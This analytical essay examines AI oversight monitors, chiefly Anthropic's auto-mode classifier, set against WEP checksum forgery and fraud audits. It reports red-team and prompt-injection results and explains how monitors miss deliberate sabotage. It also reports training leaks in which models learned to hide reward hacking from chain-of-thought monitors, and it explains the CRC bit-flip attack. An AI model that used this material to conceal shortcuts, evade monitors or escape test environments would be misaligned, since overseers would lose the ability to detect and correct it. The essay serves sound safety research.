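The second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so it can release actions but never block additional ones. False positives must therefore fall and misses must rise, or at best stay the same. In the 10,000 real actions, false alarms fell from about 850 to 40. Among the 52 overeager actions, misses rose from three or four to about nine. (6.6% of 52 is 3.4, so the first figure is presumably an average over several runs.)

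Without the second stage, it would have been hard to persuade people to use auto mode. The second stage lowers the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, so an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions instead of about 235.

The firm in the cost example would also want the second stage. Over its 1,000,000 actions a year, the first stage alone would raise about 85,000 false alarms, which would cost $425,000 at $5 each. With both stages, false alarms would cost $20,000. The second stage saves $405,000 but lets through about ten more mistakes, which cost roughly $208,000. The firm comes out ahead unless its average mistake costs more than about $39,000. A firm that also feared sabotage might prefer to use the first stage alone, because it is stricter.

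The miss rate of 17% rests on very few cases. With 9 misses in 52, the usual 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 – p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96. This gives roughly 9% to 30%. For the firm the uncertainty hardly matters, since the monitor would save it between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year and costs only $220,000.

How the 52 actions were selected matters more for deliberate harm, because the test set can include only actions that somebody noticed. A scheming model would try to do harm that nobody notices.

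In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Agents have trouble with the same judgement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested several on harmless tasks and found that just removing the statement of what the user consented to raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0% to 17.1%. This figure measures how often the agent overstepped, while Anthropic's 17% is a monitor's miss rate, so the similarity is a coincidence.

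The miss rate can be far higher when the user's wishes are unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the harmful actions. The classifier missed 70.3% even of the harmful actions it checked, and it wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and ordinary work mostly isn't. The miss rate rose without any adversary, only because the researchers changed the mix of tasks.

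Relying on consent is also risky when somebody has deceived the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which an employee was tricked into giving Claude Code a malicious request, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a check based on the user's intent would not catch it. Anthropic has since given auto mode "hard" denials, which the user cannot override. The built-in one covers leaking data, so the classifier's decision about that kind of harm no longer depends on whether the user consented.

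### The August evidence

By August Anthropic was ready to make auto mode the default, and it published new evidence comparing the classifier with human approval. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

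The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, so adding an average tester to the classifier would have raised that share by about half a percentage point. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains only part of their low refusal rate.

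The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode beats the way people typically click through prompts, but it doesn't show that auto mode beats careful review. In March Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

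Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

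Users chose their own mode, so this comparison was not randomised. Some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each step by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more of them touch production. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

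Anthropic measured a 25% gain in pull requests among business customers that had adopted auto mode. This result has the same weakness, because the engineers who switched may already have been the most enthusiastic users of agents. It is even less surprising that Claude ran nine times as long between interruptions, since the mode is meant to remove them.

Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, and it may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

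### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research tested auto mode against deliberate harm in a two-week pilot. It inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, covering general failures, data theft and threats related to AI safety. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and clearer rules about handling data. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

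On these held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would have missed about 7.8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). So the improvement probably extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. But the same team devised both sets, and another attacker might think of something quite different. Anthropic's August article doesn't include a new false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether the improvement came with more interruptions.

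The pilot is some evidence for the strategy. A monitor tuned to mistakes caught most of a set of deliberate attacks, and adversarial testing improved it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) says Apollo will apply the lessons to Watcher, its own monitor, and plans similar campaigns with other leading developers. Hobbhahn was hoping for this kind of transfer from commercial monitoring to protection against more dangerous behaviour.

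To test auto mode against prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with all the checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The trial is good evidence that the models resist these attacks by themselves, but because they left so few for auto mode to stop, it is weak evidence that the check works.

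The same trial shows more clearly what a check can add in the case of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. (OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published these results.)

Ten runs of one scenario are also less informative than ten different attacks. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the trial. Later in August an outside researcher, Rehberger, reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of five runs (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*). The samples were tiny, but an attacker needs only one attack that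 works. Willison, who accepted Anthropic's argument about approval fatigue, had already asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results and preferred to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

None of these tests used a scheming model. In Apollo's pilot, testers chose the harmful actions and inserted them into sessions that had already taken place. In the injection trial, the adversary was an outsider trying to trick an agent that was otherwise loyal to its user. A scheming model would choose its own actions over a long session, with detailed knowledge of the task and possibly of the monitor. Apollo's pilot also included more dynamic testing, but those attacks did not come from the deployed model's own behaviour either, and neither company has published separate results for that testing.

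The tests are even less informative about how likely such a model is. In the terms of the cost example, they provide some evidence about s, the chance that a measure stops an attempt at sabotage, but none about q, the chance that a model makes one. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies only to Apollo's artificial attacks, which it describes as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

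### Edits left for later review

Auto mode's second tier allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. Anthropic skips the check because people can review these edits later through version control, which records every change and can reverse it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were such edits.

Later review works fairly well for mistakes. A mistaken edit often makes a test fail or breaks the program, and the agent hasn't tried to hide it. The developer can restore the earlier version, so a delay of a few hours usually does little harm. Checking every edit immediately would slow the agent down in its most routine work.

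Sabotage is harder to leave for a later review to catch, because the saboteur wants the change to pass. The reviewer has to find a fault in code that was written to look ordinary, and may find it only after the code has run. A human reviewer also normally reads any explanation the agent gives for the change, whereas Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier in case they sway its decision.

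Reviewers may also have less time for each pull request. If auto mode does lead to 25% more pull requests and the hours for review stay the same, each one gets a fifth less time. The testers' results suggest that people's judgement can get worse as requests pile up. However, code review is more deliberate than clicking through prompts, and users' readiness to reject plans suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions.

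After the pilot, Apollo Research also asked whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or when somebody runs or publishes it. Anthropic has moved some of its checks to the later point. According to its September documentation, the classifier examines changes as the agent commits them to the project's history or sends them to a shared repository, and blocks those that would expose secrets when the code runs. It also blocks an agent from disabling security tests. These rules catch recognisable kinds of harm before a human reviewer sees the code, but the reviewer still has to find anything subtler.

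### From preview to default

Auto mode began in March as an optional preview for Team customers. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs and the configuration for customers covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, confirms the new default for recent versions in a terminal or VS Code and recommends manual mode for sensitive work.

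In under eight months, a monitor went from an optional extra to part of the normal way of using a major coding agent, without any customer having to believe in scheming. Anthropic can now add rules through ordinary software updates, as it did repeatedly over the summer. If it became worried about sabotage, it could tighten the check for a very large number of users without first persuading them to install one. But stricter rules would bring back some of the interruptions that customers adopted auto mode to avoid, and any administrator can still switch it off.

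## How checks for error fared against deception in Wi-Fi and financial audits

Long before anyone built a monitor for AI agents, engineers and accountants used checks designed for error against people who intended harm. To detect tampering, the first Wi-Fi encryption used a checksum made for noisy connections, and investors have often trusted a company's yearly audit to uncover fraud. Both checks worked well for their original purposes.

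### The checksum in WEP

The 802.11 standard for Wi-Fi, released in 1997, included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy, or WEP. Its designers wanted to stop outsiders from reading messages, joining the network or altering messages on the way. To prevent alteration, they added a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results don't match. The designers chose CRC-32, a checksum commonly used to catch transmission errors.

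A CRC, or cyclic redundancy check, treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and uses the remainder as the checksum. In this kind of division, XOR takes the place of subtraction. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. CRC-32 produces a 32-bit remainder, but a 3-bit version works the same way. Suppose the message is 1101 and the divisor is 1011. The sender adds three zeros to the message and divides:

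```
1101000
1011
 1100
 1011
  1110
  1011
   1010
   1011
    001
```

The remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 1101001. If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 1111001. The checksum of 1111 is 111, not 001, so the receiver throws the message away.

If noise scrambles the whole transmission, the 3-bit checksum has a one in eight chance of matching anyway. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so the chance falls to about one in 4.3 billion. CRC-32 does better on short bursts of interference because it catches every error confined to 32 consecutive bits.

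Somebody who alters a message on purpose can alter the checksum to match. WEP encrypted both, which might seem to prevent this. But it did so by combining them with a secret string of bits, again using XOR, so flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. An outsider who can't read the message therefore only needs to know which bits of the checksum to flip. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001) that this is easy to work out, because a CRC is linear:

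CRC(M XOR X) = CRC(M) XOR CRC(X),

where M is the message and X has a 1 in each place the outsider wants to change. As Schäfer explains in *Wireless LAN Security*, this is because two numbers that each divide exactly also give a sum that divides exactly.

In the small example, suppose 1101 is a payment of $13. An outsider who wants to change it to $15 must flip the third bit, so X is 0010 and its checksum is 110. The outsider flips the third bit of the encrypted message and the first two bits of the encrypted checksum. The receiver decrypts the message as 1111 and the checksum as 001 XOR 110 = 111, which is correct for 1111, and accepts the message. The outsider used only X in the calculation and did not need to know the original amount. *Message Modification*, a slide from a talk on the analysis, also uses a funds transfer as its example.

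No record of CRC-32's performance on noise could have revealed this weakness. A 32-bit checksum that depended on a secret key would also miss about one random corruption in 4.3 billion (2³²), so the two records would look the same after any number of messages. But anybody could make an altered message pass CRC-32, while a forger without the key would have only one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing the keyed checksum. In the terms used earlier for monitors, CRC-32 had an average detection rate above 99.9999999% and a worst-case rate of zero.

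A log of rejected messages wouldn't have helped either, since the receiver accepted skilfully altered messages as genuine. Wi-Fi also didn't need WEP's checksum to deal with noise. According to *Message Authentication in WEP*, another slide from the talk, a lower layer already had a CRC for random errors. WEP's checksum was a second CRC meant to stop tampering, and it was useless for that purpose.

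Borisov and colleagues reported carrying out only eavesdropping attacks. Altering messages would have required modifying a Wi-Fi card's internal software, which they considered harder but feasible. They understood why engineers had chosen CRC-32, which is fast and easy to build, but noted that other researchers had already published warnings against using a CRC to detect deliberate tampering. Their public summary, *Security of the WEP algorithm*, advised against relying on WEP for security.

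### Keyed checks

They recommended a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can calculate without a secret key. Wi-Fi equipment began using one in 2003 with an interim scheme called TKIP. Because TKIP had to run on existing hardware, its designers chose a code that needed little computation, Michael, which turned out to be weak. In *Practical Side-Channel Attacks against WPA-TKIP*, Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef (2019) recovered Michael's key in one to four minutes and urged people to stop using TKIP. WPA2 introduced a much stronger code in 2004. Checks had to be designed with an adversary in mind, but people still had to attack them to find out whether they worked.

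TKIP kept the old checksum, a CRC, but gave it the more suitable job of catching accidental errors. The receiver tests the CRC first and silently discards any message that fails, since noise is the likely cause. A message that passes the CRC but fails the Michael integrity check suggests tampering, and after two of those within a minute the network shuts down for a minute. AI developers could similarly use a lightweight monitor to handle common accidents, so that investigators could concentrate on the few blocked actions that an honest mistake doesn't easily explain.

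Schepers and colleagues were still arguing against TKIP 18 years after the analysis of WEP. Wi-Fi was slow to change partly because manufacturers had built the early schemes into their hardware. A weak AI monitor should be easier to strengthen because it is software.

### Error and fraud in an audit

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning any false statement or omission important enough to affect the people who rely on the accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that auditors in many countries follow. Its current standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

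Under the standard, fraud differs from error only in intent. A clerk who types an extra zero by mistake and a manager who adds one deliberately may leave identical entries in the books. The IAASB acknowledges that auditors find it difficult to tell fraud from error in matters of judgement, such as accounting estimates.

Auditors are more likely to miss a material fraud than a material error, because people who commit fraud hide it, for example by forging documents, leaving transactions out of the books or lying to the auditor. If several people collude, false evidence can look convincing. Managers are especially hard to catch because they can often override the company's controls. Automated controls may reduce accidental errors, but they don't remove the risk of override. The IAASB therefore tells auditors to recognise that procedures "effective for detecting error may not be effective in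 detecting fraud".

Some of the standard's requirements would make little sense if auditors were looking only for honest mistakes. Auditors must make part of their testing unpredictable, because insiders who know the usual procedures can hide fraud more easily. They might visit a site unannounced or test accounts that would normally be too small to matter. When auditors find a fraud, they must also reconsider how much they can trust the evidence they have already gathered, including what managers have told them. A company that catches an AI agent in apparent sabotage would have the same reason to recheck the agent's earlier work.

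Auditors must also treat managers overriding controls as a risk at every company, whatever they think of its managers. They therefore don't have to estimate the chance that a manager is dishonest before checking. This avoids the problem in the cost example, where a finance department with no records of sabotage might put its probability at zero. The IAASB has made the check compulsory, so an audit firm that left it out to undercut its rivals would break the standard.

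### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated in which people defrauded their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
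| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| By accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Other methods | 10% |

Although 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts, external auditors were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds, fewer than were discovered by accident.

The 2% doesn't measure how often external audits detect fraud, because ACFE's cases include only frauds that somebody found. In many of them, a colleague may have spoken up before the auditors could notice. The median loss was $104,000, which may be immaterial at a large company, so finding it may not have been part of the auditors' job. The frauds that external auditors did find had a median loss above $330,000. The survey also can't count frauds that people didn't attempt because they expected an audit.

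Ordinary error checks did more to detect fraud than the external audit's share might suggest. Account reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as a company's cash records and its bank statement. Companies would do it even if all their staff were honest. It uncovered 5% of the frauds, and those had typically lasted eight months, compared with twelve for all cases.

Error checks also leave records that investigators can use later. A company records each transaction partly so that its staff can find and correct mistakes, and auditors search the same entries for signs of manipulation. The IAASB also requires auditors to compare earlier estimates with what happened, which can expose a manager whose estimates always err in a convenient direction. Logs that a firm keeps to find out why its AI agent broke something could be just as useful in a sabotage investigation. But fraudsters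 may alter the records, and the IAASB warns that changes inside automated systems can leave little or no visible trace. The logs will therefore help only if the agent cannot rewrite them, which is why auto mode's rule against an agent writing to its own session records is useful.

ACFE's figures are also some evidence that a second purpose helps get a control installed. The most common controls among fraud victims were a code of conduct (88%), an external audit (83%) and an internal audit department (80%). ACFE explains that these controls are often required by regulators and usually serve purposes besides stopping fraud.

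Controls aimed more directly at fraud were less common. Only 44% of the victims held surprise audits, and 27% rotated jobs or made staff take holidays, during which a substitute might notice something wrong. Median losses were about half as large at companies that held surprise audits. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, gives a 49% reduction for job rotation and compulsory holidays. These are only correlations, since companies that hold surprise audits may also be better run in other ways. Still, if many companies go without these controls against fraud, a loss they know about, developers will probably be even slower to adopt measures against sabotage they have never seen.

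### The expectation gap

The German payments company Wirecard filed for insolvency in 2020 after admitting that about $2.6 billion of the assets on its balance sheet probably didn't exist. After failures like this, people ask how the auditors missed the problem. IAASB's *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a discussion paper that lists Wirecard among several such cases, describes an "expectation gap" between what people expect from an audit and what an audit is. For fraud, the gap is largely that people believe a clean audit rules it out, while the standards require auditors to obtain only reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

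Two accountants' bodies, ACCA and CA ANZ, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries and found that 35% expected auditors always to identify and report any fraud (ACCA, 2019). ACCA called this expectation impossible to meet.

There is less agreement about who is at fault. The gap could exist because the public misunderstands what auditors do, because auditors fall short of their own standards, or because people want audits to do more than the standards require. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, attributed the gap mostly to misunderstanding (CAQ, 2021). By contrast, ICAEW's *The audit expectation gap* (2021) reports that Pensions & Investment Research Consultants, which advises investors, attacked the premise of the IAASB's consultation and wanted the board to withdraw it. If the public misunderstands audits, auditors can explain them better, which is cheap, but if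 audit work is poor or too narrow, auditors have to do more of it.

Explaining auditors' responsibilities doesn't seem to have been enough to close the gap. ACCA found little evidence that the gap had narrowed since the term came into use, partly because people can expect more as auditors become able to do more. The IAASB eventually changed the audit work too. *ISA 240 (Revised)* clarifies auditors' responsibilities, puts more emphasis on fraud in risk assessments, and requires auditors to say more about fraud in their reports on publicly traded companies.

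Customers could similarly overestimate AI monitors even if no developer makes a misleading claim. A customer who remembers only that auto mode caught 93% of Apollo's attacks may believe it would catch 93% of anything a scheming model tried, despite Anthropic's warning. As with safety-washing, the remedy probably includes testing monitors against deliberate sabotage, because even a careful explanation of what a test left out doesn't improve the monitor.

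### How far the comparisons apply to AI monitors

The comparisons are closest when the adversary can choose its actions and knows how the check works. The formula for CRC-32 was public, so an outsider could calculate exactly which changes would pass. A dishonest finance director has usually been through several audits and knows roughly what the auditors will ask for. A scheming model might similarly have many actions to choose from, and it could learn something about the monitor from published documentation or from the reasons it receives when the monitor blocks an action.

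Knowing the rules helps a scheming model less when another model applies them. Nobody can calculate what a language model will decide about a particular action, as an outsider could calculate a CRC-32 checksum, so the scheming model would have to guess. Suppose its plan needs five harmful actions and each has a 50% chance of getting past the monitor. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if a single blind spot in the monitor covers either all five actions or none, the chance is still 50%.

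The Wi-Fi comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. CRC-32 does not assess harm, whereas a monitor that catches a careless deletion will often catch a malicious one too, as Apollo's pilot suggested. A monitor's good record of catching accidents is therefore some evidence that it would catch sabotage.

A model may also be unable to control its behaviour precisely enough to hide what it is doing. In ACFE's survey, 84% of people who committed fraud had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as unusual closeness to a supplier or a refusal to take holidays. Investigators reported these signs after learning who was guilty, so the signs may have been much less obvious beforehand. A scheming model might similarly reveal its aim in its chain of thought or make a clumsy first attempt. This protection will probably weaken if models get better at controlling what they write and do.

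AI developers can rely less on tips than companies facing fraud can. Tips uncover far more frauds than any other method, and more than half come from employees. An agent that works alone overnight has no colleagues to become suspicious. Users can report what they notice in the morning, but they usually see only the finished result, not how the agent produced it.

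## Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning

When some of Apollo's attacks got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the monitoring classifier more information and clearer rules but did not change the agent. A developer can instead train the agent until the monitor flags less. Fewer flags may then mean that the agent misbehaves less, or only that its misbehavior is harder for the monitor to detect.

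Developers do much of this training by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be another AI model or a program that runs tests. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might make a program print the answers the tests expect. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can often catch this, because models commonly state such plans outright. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that some wrote "Let's hack".

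A developer might penalise such sentences. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt at a hard task passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The developer then subtracts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Invented example | Average score before the penalty | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut the model writes about | 1 | 0 |
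| Shortcut the model doesn't mention | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work scores higher than a shortcut that the model writes about, so the penalty may remove some cheating. But a silent shortcut scores higher than both, and training will favour it once the model happens to try it, provided the model can carry it out without writing down the steps. If working silently cut the model's success rate to 30%, honest work would score best.

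*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) makes a similar condition central to Google DeepMind's case for preserving written reasoning. Models often leave things out of their reasoning on easy tasks, but on hard ones they need to write out their steps to get the right answer. Sabotage that takes difficult planning should therefore leave traces in the reasoning. Printing the expected answers takes very little planning, so a model can easily do it without mentioning it.

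In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi turns this into a rule. Developers should train on the result they want and never on the signal they use to detect misbehavior, because training on that signal teaches the model to defeat it.

### What happened in Google's run

Google gave a real example on October 13, 2026, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's safety work on its new model. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which Google published with the model.

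During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period. These percentages are out of all shortcuts, not all tasks, so they don't show how often the model cheated.

The passage Cheng quotes gives no counts of tasks or shortcuts, so totals can't be calculated from it, but the percentages can be compared. For an example that starts with 100 shortcuts, one assumption is that the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts. An alternative assumption is that the 61% fall in hacking-related words means the model discussed 61% fewer shortcuts.

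| Per 100 shortcuts at the start | Start | End, if all shortcuts rose 26% | End, if discussed shortcuts fell 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed | 88.8 | 80.1 | 34.6 |
| Silent | 11.2 | 45.9 | 19.8 |
| Total | 100 | 126 | 54.5 |

The two suppositions can't both be true. If shortcuts rose 26%, the number the model discussed fell only about 10%, so the 61% drop must partly reflect something else, such as the model using fewer incriminating words each time. If discussed shortcuts fell 61%, total cheating nearly halved, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in suspicious features. The first supposition is probably closer to the truth because the 61% figure comes from counting words, though suspicious features are only an indirect sign of cheating.

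Silent shortcuts increase in both columns. They would have fallen only if the total number of shortcuts had dropped by more than 69% (11.2/36.4 ≈ 0.31), and nothing in Google's results suggests a drop that large.

Google has some evidence that the penalty caused the model to write less about hacking. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the drop did not have an unrelated cause, such as reasoning getting shorter as training goes on, though it is only one other run.

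An engineer following the run on a dashboard that counted admitted shortcuts would have seen the count fall in either case, and might well have concluded that the penalty was working and increased it. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would have missed 11.2% of shortcuts at the start and 36.4% at the end. Its alerts could not have revealed this increase, which Google saw only because it also examined the solutions.

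### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders could read the chains of thought of the models they scored. It found the error by building a system to detect such exposure and scanning earlier training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect on how well a monitor could read the models' reasoning.

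Redwood Research, an outside group that studies AI risk, saw a draft of the disclosure and published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI relied mainly on two findings. Letting the grader read the reasoning made no easily measured difference to its scores, and a general measure of how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

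Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of its extra concern. The rest comes from effects too small or too specific for those tests to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected 1.5% of attempts, or 15 attempts in a million, and the grader marked it down only then. The review's figure is 150, apparently because of a multiplication error. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the general measure would stay the same.

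The review estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this sort. Even then, the chain of thought would probably still reveal any attempt by the model to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad aims.

Anthropic had disclosed a larger leak in April. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic said it did not know how far this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have had some effect on its ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

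Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) traced the leak to several misconfigurations in software that had grown messy. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production training environments (the simulated tasks and their grading code) for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is much more critical of Anthropic than the other review is of OpenAI. It points out that Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller leak in the training of Opus 4.6, and argues that the company should have changed its processes then. It estimates that someone could have noticed the 8% leak in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received.

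Someone who read 100 random examples would very likely see at least one of the affected 8%, since the chance of missing them all is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the same reader would miss the leak 22% of the time. The earlier Anthropic leak affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the reader would miss it about 99% of the time. Small leaks therefore need an automatic test. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in an attempt and checking whether the score changes.

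### Why the results differ

Google saw a model conceal more, OpenAI found no clear effect, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether there was one. Nobody has established why the results differ, but the most likely reason is that the pressure was stronger in some cases than in others. Google's penalty was aimed at shortcuts, which the reasoning often mentioned, so the model could gain a lot by leaving them out. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning but seem to have given almost the same scores as they would have without it, so they probably put little pressure on it.

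The companies also measured different things. Google looked for silent shortcuts, the behaviour that its penalty would encourage, whereas OpenAI's general measure could miss a narrow change. The share of attempts affected is also a poor guide to the risk. Redwood Research thinks even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's training may be larger than almost all the published experiments on this question.

To try to address the issue of scale, OpenAI ran several experiments that deliberately let graders influence the reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any released model. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but noted that a model might stop mentioning bad aims long before other properties changed, such as how confident its reasoning sounds. An experiment that varied the strength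 of the penalty and counted how often the model misbehaved without mentioning it at each level would help settle the question.

Redwood Research mentions two ways that models can become harder to read without such an accident. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on the older models' omissions, and training a model to write tidy final answers can make its reasoning tidier too.

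### Fixing the fault without hiding it

A developer that finds a model cheating can repair the task instead of penalising the model for admitting it. If the tests in the invented example could no longer be fooled, a shortcut would score 0 whether or not the model mentioned it, and the honest attempt would score higher, at 0.4. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says its monitors' reports are valuable for hardening its training environments, but that it avoids training directly against the monitors or using their output "as a training signal or intervention". Repairing tasks takes more work than adding a penalty, because somebody has to find and fix each flaw. During its month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for various problems.

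Anthropic also keeps some monitors out of training. It compares them to a test set, the examples researchers hold back to check whether a model has learned something general. When a monitor reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple evaluation that recreates it, tests fixes on that evaluation, and makes the training data from a third, separate source. It can then use the original monitor to check whether the fix worked on cases the model wasn't trained on.

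There is some evidence that it matters whether a model is trained against its monitor. When Anthropic had a model rework known cheats to escape its training monitor, none fell below the threshold for a severe alert after a single try, but about 40% did after repeated tries with feedback. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor.

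The separation is incomplete because people still choose remedies partly based on what the monitors find. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report the company published in August, thezvi (2026) warns that developers who know what they will measure are likely to manage it, even if they never train on it directly.

A monitor that intervenes during training is harder to separate from the training. After its security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In reinforcement learning, the model could lose its reward when the classifier ended the task but might still earn one when the classifier missed an attempt, so it would learn to escape unnoticed. Anthropic therefore changed the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

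Throwing out every attempt the classifier catches would not fully solve this, because the model would learn nothing from those attempts but would still be rewarded for successful ones the classifier missed. The developer also has to make sure that escaping doesn't help with the task.

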